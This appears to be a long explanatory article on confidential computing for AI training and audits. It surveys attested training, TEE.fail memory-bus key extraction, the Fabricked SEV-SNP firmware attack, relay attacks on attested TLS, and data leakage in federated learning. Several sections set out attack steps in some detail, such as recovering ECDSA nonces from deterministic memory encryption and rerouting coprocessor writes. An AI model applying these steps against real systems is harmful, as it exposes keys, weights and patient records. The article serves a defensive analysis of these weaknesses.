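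The researchers also tried a different multiset hash, based on elliptic curves, which nearly halved the hashing overhead on the statistics job. The running time of the version they tested depends on the data, which could leak information, so they recommend it only for public datasets. They leave training across several machines to future work, so these results don't show how much overhead the method would add for a frontier model.

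### What the formal check covered

The researchers modelled the protocol in the Tamarin prover, a tool that searches for attacks by exploring every sequence of messages an attacker could cause. They examined four versions, with the dataset in memory or on disk and the output public or secret. In their analysis, the attacker controls the network, the disk and the hypervisor.

Tamarin found no way for this attacker to learn the signing keys or a secret output. It also found no way for the attacker to get a verifier to accept a quote for a software image the hardware had not launched, or for an output the stated operation had not produced. Each version took less than 90 seconds to check.

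These results apply to the protocol's design, not to the prototype's Python code. The Tamarin analysis assumes that hashes and signatures are perfect. For datasets on disk, the model also assumes one property of the multiset hash and fetches records in numerical order, so the guarantee for random order depends on the researchers' separate manual proof.

The design assumes that Intel's processor and NVIDIA's GPU work as specified. Its threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks, including tapping memory connections, which the TEE.fail attack relies on. If the operator assigns an ordinary GPU to the job, the verifier will notice that the GPU's signed report is missing. Physically swapping the GPU is outside the threat model, and the Tamarin model treats the virtual machine and its GPU as one trusted unit from the start.

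### Checking files on their way into the GPU

Some training systems use NVIDIA's GPUDirect to load files from storage straight into GPU memory, so a program on the CPU cannot hash them as they load. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes them on the GPU instead. The publisher of a model or dataset signs its hash, and the user's GPU recomputes the hash as the file loads.

For datasets they use a lattice hash, which adds numbers where *PAL*M* multiplies them:

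LtHash(M1, …, Mk) = h(M1) + … + h(Mk) mod q

Each h(M) is a list of numbers, and the GPU adds the lists entry by entry. The order doesn't affect the sum, so the program can shuffle the data freely. It can also keep a separate total for each source. If several hospitals pooled their records, the user could check each hospital's total against that hospital's signature, even though every batch mixed their records. Going from one source to 128 made these checks take only 15% longer.

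The GPU hashed models up to 269 times faster than a CPU. With small batches, authentication on the GPU took 13% of the data-loading time for an image dataset and 5% for a text dataset, compared with 41% and 76% on a CPU.

Sentry protects the person who runs the job against files that somebody else has altered. Gan and Ghodsi assume that this person's own machine is secure. The system produces no hardware quote, so a dishonest operator could skip the check and report that it had passed. A hospital could benefit from Sentry directly on its own server, but on a rented server it would have to run Sentry inside an attested environment. Gan and Ghodsi suggest GPU enclaves, but they ran their tests on GPUs older than the H100, so Sentry's speed inside an enclave is unknown.

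### Attesting a test of a secret model

The same method of binding inputs to outputs also works for evaluations. Suppose a regulator wants to test the fine-tuned cancer model. The company won't hand over the checkpoint, and the regulator won't reveal the test cases because the company could train on them.

In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), both sides send their files to an enclave. As in attested key release, each side first checks the enclave's quote and then encrypts its files so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave runs the auditor's code on the checkpoint inside a sandbox, which stops that code from interfering with the rest of the software. The enclave releases only one overall score. A second quote binds the score to the hashes of the checkpoint, the audit code and the test data, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

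A doctor who later uses the model can check that it is the one that was audited. The enclave that serves the model compares the model's hash with the log entry and stops if they differ. It can also attach a quote to every answer, linking the question, the answer, the model and the score. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users can still learn something about the weights by asking many well-chosen questions.

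The prototype was slow because it ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. It generated 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar CPU without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of the CPU without an enclave relative to the GPU.

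Limited memory also forced them to test a compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on the GPU with a different context size. An additional quote can prove that the compressed copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. Confidential GPUs remove much of this difficulty. *PAL*M* attested an MMLU test of the same model on an H100 in under nine minutes without compressing it.

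### Old but genuine files

Hashes expose a file that differs from the expected one. In a rollback, the storage returns an older version that was once correct. Suppose a fine-tuning job saves a checkpoint every night from Monday to Wednesday, and the server restarts on Thursday morning. The program requests the latest checkpoint, but the operator supplies Monday's, which decrypts properly and has a valid signature because the same program wrote it. If training continues with Thursday's data, the final model will not include Tuesday's and Wednesday's training. An operator could also restore a version from before the company fixed a dangerous fault.

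A fresh challenge doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that the quote is new, not that the checkpoint is the latest. Schnabl and colleagues consider virtual machine rollbacks but leave replay prevention out of the protocols they describe. When users query the model, each session runs in a new enclave with empty memory and no permanent storage, so there is no earlier session to restore. But a long training run has to save its progress. *PAL*M* attests one operation at a time and doesn't address which checkpoint a resumed run should load.

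One remedy for rollback is a counter that can only go up. The program increases it with every save and stores the current number inside the signed checkpoint. On Thursday the counter is at 3, so the program refuses to load Monday's checkpoint, which contains a 1. The counter has to survive a restart and be stored where the operator can't change it, for example on a server that the hospital runs. The designers also need a rule for crashes, because if the program crashes after increasing the counter but before finishing the save, the latest checkpoint has a lower number than the counter, just as it would after a rollback.

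A log can do the same job. The program sends the hash of each checkpoint to an append-only log that the hospital keeps, and after a restart it accepts only the checkpoint whose hash is in the latest entry. All messages pass through the operator's network, so the operator could also replay an old copy of the log. To detect this, the program must send the log a fresh challenge and get a signed reply.

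A verifier who has kept all the earlier quotes can also detect a rollback afterwards. A fine-tuning quote contains the model's hashes from before and after the job. If each day's training has its own quote, Thursday's starting hash should match Wednesday's ending hash. If it matches Monday's ending hash instead, the verifier can tell that Tuesday's and Wednesday's training is missing.

Datasets can be out of date in the same way. If a patient withdraws consent in March and the hospital deletes the record, the February version of the dataset still matches the February hash. A quote for training on that version would be genuine, and the verifier would have to know the March hash to detect that the data was out of date.

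## TEE.fail: forging attestation with physical access to a server

Every quote described so far depends on a signing key that should never leave the processor's protection. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC announced TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such a key from an Intel server by recording the traffic between its processor and memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that the stolen key let them sign valid quotes for machines with no protection.

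### How encrypted memory gives away a key

The processor encrypts protected data before sending it to main memory. Someone with physical access to the server can place a recording device, called an interposer, between the memory modules and their sockets, but the recording contains only ciphertext, the encrypted form of the data. This would be of little use if the encryption gave a different result each time. On current servers it is deterministic, so the result depends only on the key, the address in memory and the data:

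ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

When a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the processor therefore sends the same ciphertext twice. Intel (2026), in *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*, describes the encryption method as a codebook and warns that a physical attacker who keeps watching can build a dictionary for each location. The processor encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so each entry needs to cover only 16 bytes.

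Suppose the hospital's program processes one patient after another and writes each patient's cancer category to the same address, with nothing else in those 16 bytes. If there are five categories, only five ciphertexts appear there. The observer can see which patients share a diagnosis, and learning one patient's diagnosis reveals it for everyone in that group. Model weights are much harder to read this way, because 16 bytes of weights can take far too many values to list in a dictionary.

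A signing key is also too long to recognise as a whole, but each signature uses a second secret, a fresh 256-bit number k, which the software processes a few bits at a time. To save time, the software first fills a table with precomputed values, then looks up one entry for each piece of k. With four-bit pieces, the table has 16 entries and k has 64 pieces. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the encrypted entries and used it to identify each value the program looked up, which gave them k piece by piece.

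The signing key then follows from the equation that every such signature satisfies:

s × k = z + r × d (mod n)

Here d is the signing key, r and s make up the signature, z comes from the signed message, and n is a public constant. An outsider normally knows neither k nor d, but anyone who learns k can solve for d, so the researchers needed to observe only one signing operation.

The attacker must also control the operating system to make the relevant data cross the part of the memory bus that the device can observe. A host operator already has this control.

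### Equipment, time and targets

The TEE.fail researchers spent less than $1,000 on their setup, using second-hand equipment. They cite a cost of around $170,000 for an earlier setup, from *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019). That attack read memory addresses, which the processor does not encrypt, to learn which parts of its memory a program used and when. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, puts the time for TEE.fail at about 15 minutes.

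TEE.fail was the first such attack on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory. The team tested 5th-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 systems. Intel's announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists 4th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. The Intel machine whose key the team extracted had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level, so a verifier who rejects every machine with missing security updates would still have accepted it.

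Two attacks on older DDR4 servers had appeared a few weeks before TEE.fail. WireTap, from much of the same team, also recorded memory traffic, and it yielded an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes, according to the Ritual employee's essay. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, instead uses a device that makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which lets the attacker read and change protected data. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros.

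### From one key to any number of false quotes

Intel certifies a provisioning key for each processor. An Intel program, the provisioning certification enclave, uses that key to certify a second key, which the quoting enclave uses to sign quotes. Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning key and used it to certify a signing key of their own. They could then sign any SGX or TDX quote on any computer, and the certificates still led back to Intel.

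In one demonstration, the forged quote contained nonsensical measurements and still passed as "UpToDate". A verifier who compared those measurements with reference values would have rejected the quote, but an attacker who knows the reference values can write them into it.

A thief could therefore decrypt the company's weights without touching the server that holds them. The thief could buy an Intel server, extract its provisioning key at home, and request the data key from the key broker with a forged quote containing the approved measurement, the broker's fresh challenge and the thief's own public key. Unless the broker also checks which processor the quote came from, it would send the data key, and the thief could open any copy of the encrypted weights. An operator could deceive the hospital in the same way and receive the patient records on an unprotected machine. The attack also undermines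 quotes about training data, because a forger can include the hash of a dataset that the machine never read.

The researchers also got past NVIDIA's GPU attestation by taking a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer and presenting it as their own. They do not claim to have extracted a signing key from an NVIDIA GPU. The attack worked because a verifier relies on the CPU's quote to establish that the program reporting on the GPU runs in a protected virtual machine, and the researchers could forge that quote. They tested it on a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, both built with dstack, Phala Network's kit for running software in TDX virtual machines. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran outside any TEE.

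An attacker can also extract other keys from an enclave, so better protection for Intel's attestation keys alone would not solve the problem. Secret Network, a blockchain for private transactions, stores one master key in the enclaves of all the computers that validate its transactions. Chuang and colleagues obtained this master key by extracting a private key directly from one computer's enclave, without attacking the attestation keys. An operator might use the same method to extract the temporary private key needed to receive the company's data key, even if every quote were genuine.

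On AMD's processors, the researchers also extracted a program's own signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Zen 5 has a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop a device attached to the memory bus. OpenSSL's signing code takes the same steps whatever the key, which defends against attackers who measure running time, but the values it reads and writes still vary with the key.

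### Whether physical attacks are in scope

Intel replied that TEE.fail did not change its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. In a separate statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel traced that position to a paper it published in 2021 and said it did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier that a software or hardware flaw normally gets. AMD said in its bulletin on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it planned no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope.

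Chuang and colleagues accept that vendors designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators provide the physical security, but object that many applications use TEEs explicitly to avoid having to trust the operator. One example is BuilderNet, an Ethereum system that processes transactions worth millions of dollars a month. They showed that a malicious BuilderNet operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

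The vendors disclosed this limit, but it does not fit well with the usual reason for buying the product. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEEs as separating whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it and whoever controls the data. Excluding this kind of eavesdropping also falls short of the Confidential Computing Consortium's expectation that a TEE should offer some defence against it.

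The importance of the exclusion depends on where the server is. A large cloud provider has guards, cameras and biometric locks, and the Ritual employee argues that installing a device on a live server there would involve several people, any of whom might talk. A customer who runs the company's model on its own premises doesn't face these obstacles, and the Weight Custody Manifest is meant for such customers. A developer that trains in its own building and has to convince an auditor doesn't face them either. The $1,000 cost would not deter either of them if they had a motive to cheat.

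### Better memory encryption

The obvious fix is to vary the encryption so that equal data no longer produces equal ciphertext. Intel's older SGX for personal computers did this by changing an input to the encryption on every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this stronger protection on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. They call for research into encryption that offers the stronger protection for large memories.

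Existing servers cannot get this repair. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update, which changes a processor's built-in instructions after sale, cannot alter the part of the chip that encrypts memory. Recent Xeons have an optional integrity mode, which stores a short check value with each piece of memory and detects many changes to it. Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but it doesn't help against a device that only reads memory traffic. Even with the mode on, Intel claims only partial confidentiality against physical attacks, and no protection against an attacker who restores old memory contents.

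Intel suggests that programmers mix random values into sensitive data that could take only a few values. Adding randomness once only makes the dictionary larger, so the program would have to change the random values on every write, which takes extra storage. This may be practical for a few short keys, but it would be much harder for all the software in a virtual machine, including libraries that the company did not write.

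Newer hardware had not clearly solved the problem by autumn 2026. Intel's description of its memory protection, revised in April 2026, still contains the codebook warning. Sakurai (2026) concludes in *TEE Anchor*, published in September, that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic in 2026. An article in StorageReview lists "physical and side-channel attack mitigations" among the features of Venice, AMD's next generation of server processors, but does not specify which attacks they stop. According to TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*, AMD aims to release the 256-core model in the last quarter of 2026 and the full range in 2027. Customers will therefore be renting older servers for some time, whatever protection Venice provides.

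### Proof of location and lists of approved processors

The other remedy is to accept quotes only from machines in places where an attacker cannot reach the memory. It relies on the processor identifier in Intel's certificate for each provisioning key, which an attacker cannot choose freely. If an attacker forges a quote with the key from a server at home, the quote carries that server's identifier, whatever measurement the attacker writes in.

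Sakurai's design, TEE Anchor, uses this as follows.

1. The cloud provider reads the identifier of each of its processors from evidence that the manufacturer has signed.
2. The provider signs a certificate for each identifier with its own key and publishes it.
3. The company's key broker checks a quote in the usual way, then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the provider's certificate.
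4. If they match and the provider hasn't revoked the certificate, the broker accepts the machine.

The extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds for a TDX quote, adding 36% to the time of the ordinary check. The provider can also withdraw a certificate as soon as it sells a server or suspects an attack, without waiting for Intel.

Several other schemes tie a machine to an organisation or a place. The table draws on Sakurai and the Ritual employee's essay, and includes a design from *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025).

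| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nitro | Amazon, in the quote itself | available only from Amazon |
| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft, through a virtual security chip | outsiders cannot match Microsoft's underlying software to its published source |
| AMD's VLEK | a cloud provider, with a key that AMD certifies | apparently not open to other organisations |
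| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | the machine's owner | covers only SGX and TDX |
| TEE Anchor | any organisation that manages servers | a prototype |
| Rezabek and colleagues' design | the cloud provider, through a separate or virtual security chip | adds that chip's own weaknesses and takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | independent witnesses who check the hardware | someone has to verify each processor |

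Intel's scheme is the closest to TEE Anchor. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard from July, defines the endorsement as a signed statement that a specific machine belongs to a named owner. A factory reset gives the machine a new identity, so old endorsements stop working. The Ritual employee described the tools as unreleased, but by September Sakurai reported that Intel was shipping them with its attestation software.

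Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines had no such endorsement when that essay appeared. According to the essay, anyone can download the firmware Google publishes, start it on a server in a basement, and get a quote that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. Google was reportedly working on a way to tie quotes to its own machines.

According to the same essay, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them afterwards. Secret Network now admits computers hosted on Azure without manual approval, while other computers must be on an approved list or be voted in.

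These schemes stop a thief who runs a server at home, but they don't stop the operator of a listed server. A certificate shows which organisation manages a machine, but it can't show whether the organisation's staff have tampered with the memory. Sakurai does not cover attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, leaving that risk to the organisation. The hospital would therefore be trusting the operator again, at least to guard the building, although the TEE would still protect its records from remote intruders and other customers.

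If the hospital has two operators run the same job and their results differ, it learns that something went wrong. But the second operator also holds the patient records, so they could leak from one more place. An auditor checking a developer's own data centre gains little from a list that the developer signed, and would need somebody independent to inspect the servers and watch them during the run.

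## Fabricked and relay attacks: defeating attestation without opening the server

Guards and lists of approved processors protect against an attacker who has to reach a server's memory modules, but not against an approved server's operator who can cheat in software. Fabricked, an attack from ETH Zurich, lets the operator do this by exploiting faults in AMD's implementation. Relay attacks exploit a weakness in the protocol that connects a customer to an attested machine, and can mislead the customer even when the quote is genuine.

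### Writes that never reach memory

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) attacks SEV-SNP, the technology behind AMD's confidential virtual machines. SEV-SNP relies on a table in main memory that records who may use each 4-kilobyte page. The hardware checks this table on every access to main memory, which stops the hypervisor from writing to the hospital's pages or to the table itself. A security coprocessor on the chip fills in the table when the host turns SEV-SNP on.

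An AMD server processor consists of several smaller chips, and a network called Infinity Fabric carries data among these chips, memory and attached devices. The coprocessor sets the routing rules for memory, but the motherboard's firmware sets the rules for devices. AMD's threat model treats this firmware as untrusted. The firmware is supposed to send the coprocessor a request to lock the rules before the operating system starts, and the attack begins by skipping that request.

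1. The operator installs altered motherboard firmware that never requests the lock.
2. The hypervisor fills the table's area of memory with entries of its own choosing.
3. The hypervisor adds a device rule that covers the same addresses, then asks the coprocessor to turn SEV-SNP on.
4. The coprocessor writes the secure entries. The fabric applies the device rule first and sends them to an address where no device answers, so they disappear. The start-up still succeeds.
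5. The hypervisor restores the old routing. The operator can now change the table at will.

The attack depends on two faults. The coprocessor's firmware did not check that the rules were locked. The fabric also applied device rules to the coprocessor's memory writes, though it does not apply them to writes from the ordinary processor cores. The researchers could not determine whether the second fault is a hardware bug.

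### Reading memory and forging reports

A confidential virtual machine has a debug mode that lets the hypervisor have the machine's memory decrypted. The attestation report shows whether this mode is on, so a careful customer would refuse a machine with it enabled. Schlüter and colleagues turned debug mode on after the customer had checked the report. The setting is stored in an encrypted page that only the table protects from the hypervisor. They overwrote the 16 bytes containing the setting with arbitrary values, and each attempt had a 50% chance of turning debug mode on. Over 1,006 trials, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The virtual machine could not detect the change, and the operator could then read or alter the records and the weights.

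The same page holds the measurement. The researchers started an approved image, copied its encrypted measurement, and then started an altered image. Just before the customer asked for a report, they pasted the copy over the altered image's measurement. The coprocessor signed a report for the approved image every time.

The false report comes from the server's own chip, unlike a quote forged with a key stolen through TEE.fail, so the report would pass a check against a list of approved processors.

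The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor on a motherboard that accepts custom firmware. They had no suitable board for older generations, and they did not try the attack on rented cloud machines because they feared disabling them. Some motherboards reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, but SEV-SNP does not check for this protection, and cloud providers often use their own boards.

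### Patches that a verifier can check

Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD on 3 August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), an advisory published on 14 April, lists it as CVE-2025-54510 with a severity of 5.9 out of 10. The advisory's description mentions only some Zen 5 products, but its list of fixes also includes older processors.

| EPYC series | Fixed firmware released | Minimum SEV-SNP version to accept |
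|---|---|---|
| 9005 (Zen 5) | 26 November 2025 | 5 |
| 7003 | 2 December 2025 | 29, with an additional mitigation flag |
| 8004 and 9004 | 15 December 2025 | 28 |

The hospital can use the last column to check for the fix itself. AMD's coprocessor derives its signing key from a secret in the chip and the version numbers of its firmware, as Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains. A machine with old firmware therefore cannot sign as an updated one, even if the operator has forged its measurement.

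The verifier has to make this comparison correctly. Meta runs AI features for WhatsApp users inside TEEs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how Meta began checking the versions against AMD's signed certificate, which compromised firmware cannot alter. The WhatsApp client's source code contains the minimum versions. The audit also found that the server's reports had contained neither a timestamp nor a challenge from the client.

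Meta also publishes a revocation list for its own software every three hours, and each signature on the list expires after 24 hours. An operator who withholds a new list can therefore hide a revocation for at most about a day.

Cloud providers must learn of a flaw before their customers do, because the providers install the patch. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, which matters when the provider is the suspected attacker. AMD released the Zen 5 fix four and a half months before its advisory, and during that time customers had no public warning that they should demand the fix.

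The minimum version also has to keep rising. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) report another attack through the fabric, which has its own CVE numbers. They moved the addresses of internal devices, such as the power management unit, and so made the coprocessor write values the attacker chose.

### Binding a quote to a connection

Up-to-date firmware doesn't help the hospital if its connection leads to another machine. In *Separate but Together*, Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues point out that a client needs a guarantee that its encrypted channel ends inside the TEE.

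Most encrypted channels on the internet use the TLS protocol. It opens with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. In attested TLS, the server also sends a quote. Binding the quote to the connection means including in it a value unique to that connection, so that the quote is useless on any other.

A fresh challenge does not prevent a relay attack if the quote covers only the challenge. Sardar (2026), of TU Dresden, outlines such an attack in conference slides. For the hospital, it would go as follows.

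1. The hospital connects to what it believes is the protected machine, but the attacker's machine answers. The hospital sends its challenge.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the genuine machine and forwards the challenge.
3. The genuine machine returns a valid quote, and the attacker passes it on.
4. The hospital accepts the quote and sends its patient records, encrypted with keys that the attacker holds.

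The attacker can then forward each request to the genuine service. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* that the hospital keeps receiving correct answers and has no reason to suspect anything.

If the attestation also covers the server's public key, as in attested key release, the attack is harder because the attacker needs the matching private key. Sardar (2026) warns in slides for an IETF meeting that this protection is lost if a bug leaks the private key or if someone outside the TEE supplied it.

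In a diversion attack, the client connects to a different server from the intended one. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) traces the attack to protocols that send the quote in place of the certificate that normally identifies the server. The client can then verify which software is running, but not whose server it is running on.

### Seven bindings that fail

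In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, a tool that analyses a protocol's design for possible attacks, to examine seven ways of binding a quote sent during the handshake. They checked whether each method ties the quote to the shared secret, to the key that encrypts the handshake, and to the key that encrypts the client's data afterwards.

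| What the quote covers | Where the team found it | What it is tied to |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS challenge | Meta's Private Processing | none of the three |
| Client's separate attestation challenge | no example given | none of the three |
| Server's public key | no example given | none of the three |
| Attestation challenge and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | none of the three |
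| Early exporter, a value derived during the handshake | no example given | shared secret |
| Early exporter and attestation challenge | no example given | shared secret |
| Early exporter, attestation challenge and public key | an IETF draft | shared secret |

The team's own proposal also ties the quote to the handshake key. Neither it nor any of the seven reaches the data key, which protects the patient records. The way TLS derives that key explains why:

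data key = f(shared secret, record of the handshake)

The record runs to the end of the server's part of the handshake, so it includes the message that carries the quote. The key therefore doesn't exist when the server has to produce the quote. Sardar and colleagues conclude that a strong binding may be impossible if the server sends the quote only during the handshake.

### How exposed the systems are

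The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, was published on 26 March 2026 with a severity score of 7.5. It affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for confidential AI work, on both AMD and Intel hardware. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists measures that reduce the risk, such as stricter checks of firmware versions, but no complete workaround.

Sardar and colleagues stress that the attack works "even without physical access". This is true if the attestation quote covers only a challenge. Against Cocos AI, the attacker must first extract a private key from the TEE, which according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* requires physical access or an advanced attack such as a side channel. In that case the relay exploits an earlier break-in, although a bug in the server's own code could also expose the key.

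The team also compares the score of 7.5 with Fabricked's 5.9 and calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because the two scores come from different versions of the scoring system. Unlike Fabricked, a relay against Cocos AI needs a stolen key.

The vendors have largely accepted the finding. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* says Meta's system, Contrast and the Consortium's prototype are also vulnerable. Edgeless Systems published its own advisory on 29 July 2026, with a severity of 7.4.

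Meta's case is less clear. The team lists Meta's quote as covering only the client's challenge, but Meta's white paper, which has been revised several times, describes a quote that also covers a public key created inside the TEE for each request. If the deployed system works that way, a simple relay would fail and the attacker would need the private key. That design would still resemble the combination of challenge and public key that failed in the analysis.

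### Replacing the protocol

Requiring a minimum firmware version cannot stop a relay attack, because the quote comes from a genuine machine that may be fully patched. Stopping the attack requires changing how the client and server connect.

Sardar and colleagues want the server to send its quote after the handshake, when the data key exists and the quote can cover a value derived from the finished connection. Long jobs need fresh quotes anyway, so the team sees little reason to keep the one in the handshake. They believe the later quote gives the full binding, but in the talk abstract *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar describes the formal analysis as still under way.

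The IETF has no finished standard for this. The proposers of one vulnerable draft withdrew it on 23 July 2026, a day after the Consortium's prototype was archived. At the end of August, Sardar and colleagues still considered two other drafts vulnerable. One of these drafts adds a later quote to the one in the handshake. Sardar and colleagues concede that this may prevent relay attacks, but they object to the extra complexity. Their critique is only a draft, but the research behind it passed peer review for the ESORICS 2026 conference.

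Two other designs try to protect existing services. Gu and colleagues attest that the server's contribution to the shared secret came from inside the protected machine, and hold back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds. This requires no changes to applications or TLS software. Sakurai argues that checking which organisation owns the machine also counters relay attacks, assuming nobody can extract keys at a trustworthy organisation. Checking ownership would not protect a quote that covers only a challenge, because the relayed quote does come from the approved machine.

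### Dependence on chipmakers

Even with a sound protocol, the hospital still has to trust the company that made the chip. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, which is a problem for European governments that want cloud services independent of foreign suppliers. A spokesperson for the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, told The Register that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty" and does not remove dependence on services such as key management. Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) quote her in an earlier version of the same draft as support for their findings, but her statement is about dependence on suppliers, not relay attacks.

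France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, goes further in a position paper. It advises users who face such threats to avoid shared infrastructure run by providers they cannot trust, and to use confidential computing as extra protection on dedicated hardware. Following that advice would defeat the hospital's purpose in renting a TEE.

The security blog Unmitigated Risk defends the technology by citing systems in use. Signal uses TEEs to hide users' contacts from its own servers, and Apple publishes the software of its Private Cloud Compute so that outsiders can check it. The blog argues that such privacy would be hard to achieve any other way. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) adds that relay attacks do not break the hardware's root of trust. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software and says that its design already avoids the flaw.

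The defenders are right that an ordinary rented server would protect the hospital less, but this does not answer the BSI's objection, because a TEE leaves the hospital dependent on the chipmaker for root certificates, repairs, and the information outsiders need to look for faults. Schlüter and colleagues could analyse AMD's start-up process partly because AMD publishes much of the code. They gave up on a similar study of Intel's processors because Intel keeps the corresponding checks secret. Google's Project Zero had reviewed Intel TDX for attacks by malicious motherboard firmware and found no weakness, but it too complained about missing specifications and source code.

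## Keeping data on trusted machines and checking the work sent out

The hospital would depend less on a remote host if it kept the patient records on its own computers. In federated learning, the data stays with its owners, who send out only the changes to the model that result from training on it. Another arrangement keeps the secrets and random choices on a small trusted processor, which sends the heavy arithmetic to a fast, untrusted GPU and checks the results.

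### One round of federated learning

Suppose several hospitals want to train one cancer model together without pooling their records. A round of training would go as follows.

1. A coordinating server sends every hospital the current weights.
2. Each hospital trains the model briefly on its own records and computes an update, the difference between its new weights and the ones it received.
3. Each hospital sends its update to the server.
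4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the weights, and starts the next round.

With K participants and updates Δ1 to ΔK, the server computes:

new weights = old weights + (Δ1 + … + ΔK) / K

Google has trained models for its phone keyboard, Gboard, this way. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 3,000 rounds, with 6,500 phones in each, that took 38 days. A phone could take part only while it was charging, was on Wi-Fi and had enough battery.

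Federated learning suits the hospitals better than the company, because every participant receives the model's weights. The model also has to be small enough for each participant to compute an update on its own machines.

### What an update reveals

The records stay with each participant, but the update sent to the server is computed from them. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research showing that a dishonest server can learn a lot about one participant by inspecting individual updates.

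A simple case shows how. A unit in a network's first layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and then adds a constant called the bias. If a hospital trains on a single record x, the gradients for that unit are:

- gradient for the weights = e × x
- gradient for the bias = e

Here e is a single number that measures how the model's error changes with the unit's output. Suppose the patient's record contains the values 60, 4 and 1, and e is 0.5. The gradients for the weights are then 30, 2 and 0.5, and the gradient for the bias is 0.5. The server can recover the record by dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient.

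When an update combines many records, the same division gives only a weighted average of them. But the server chooses the weights it sends out, so a dishonest server can make the unit respond to only one record in the batch, and the average is then that record.

Secure aggregation hides individual updates by having the participants add random numbers that cancel in the total. If two updates are 5 and 7 and the shared random number is 100, one participant adds it and sends 105, the other subtracts it and sends −93, and the server gets the sum of 12. The method doesn't protect a participant's data if the server invents the other participants. Eichner and colleagues describe an operator who combines one real user with many simulated ones that all hold the value zero, so that the sum is the real user's data.

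### What the finished model reveals

Even if nobody sees an update, the finished model can reveal what it was trained on. Attestation doesn't prevent this, because it protects the data only while the program runs, and the program is supposed to release the model.

One way to measure the leak is a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. For a model trained on cancer records, membership alone could reveal that someone was a patient. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, ran such attacks on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. At a setting that wrongly flagged one in a thousand photographs from outside the training data, an attack identified 1.14% of the training photographs, about eleven times what guessing would achieve.

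Differential privacy limits this leak by making the result nearly independent of any single record. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one patient's record, and let M be the training procedure. For every set S of possible models, the procedure must satisfy:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε = 2 and δ = 0, adding or removing one patient's record can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely.

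The usual training method, DP-SGD, achieves this in two steps. It shortens every record's gradient to a maximum length C, so that no patient can pull the model far, and it adds random noise to the total before updating the weights:

noisy gradient = (sum of shortened gradients + noise) / batch size

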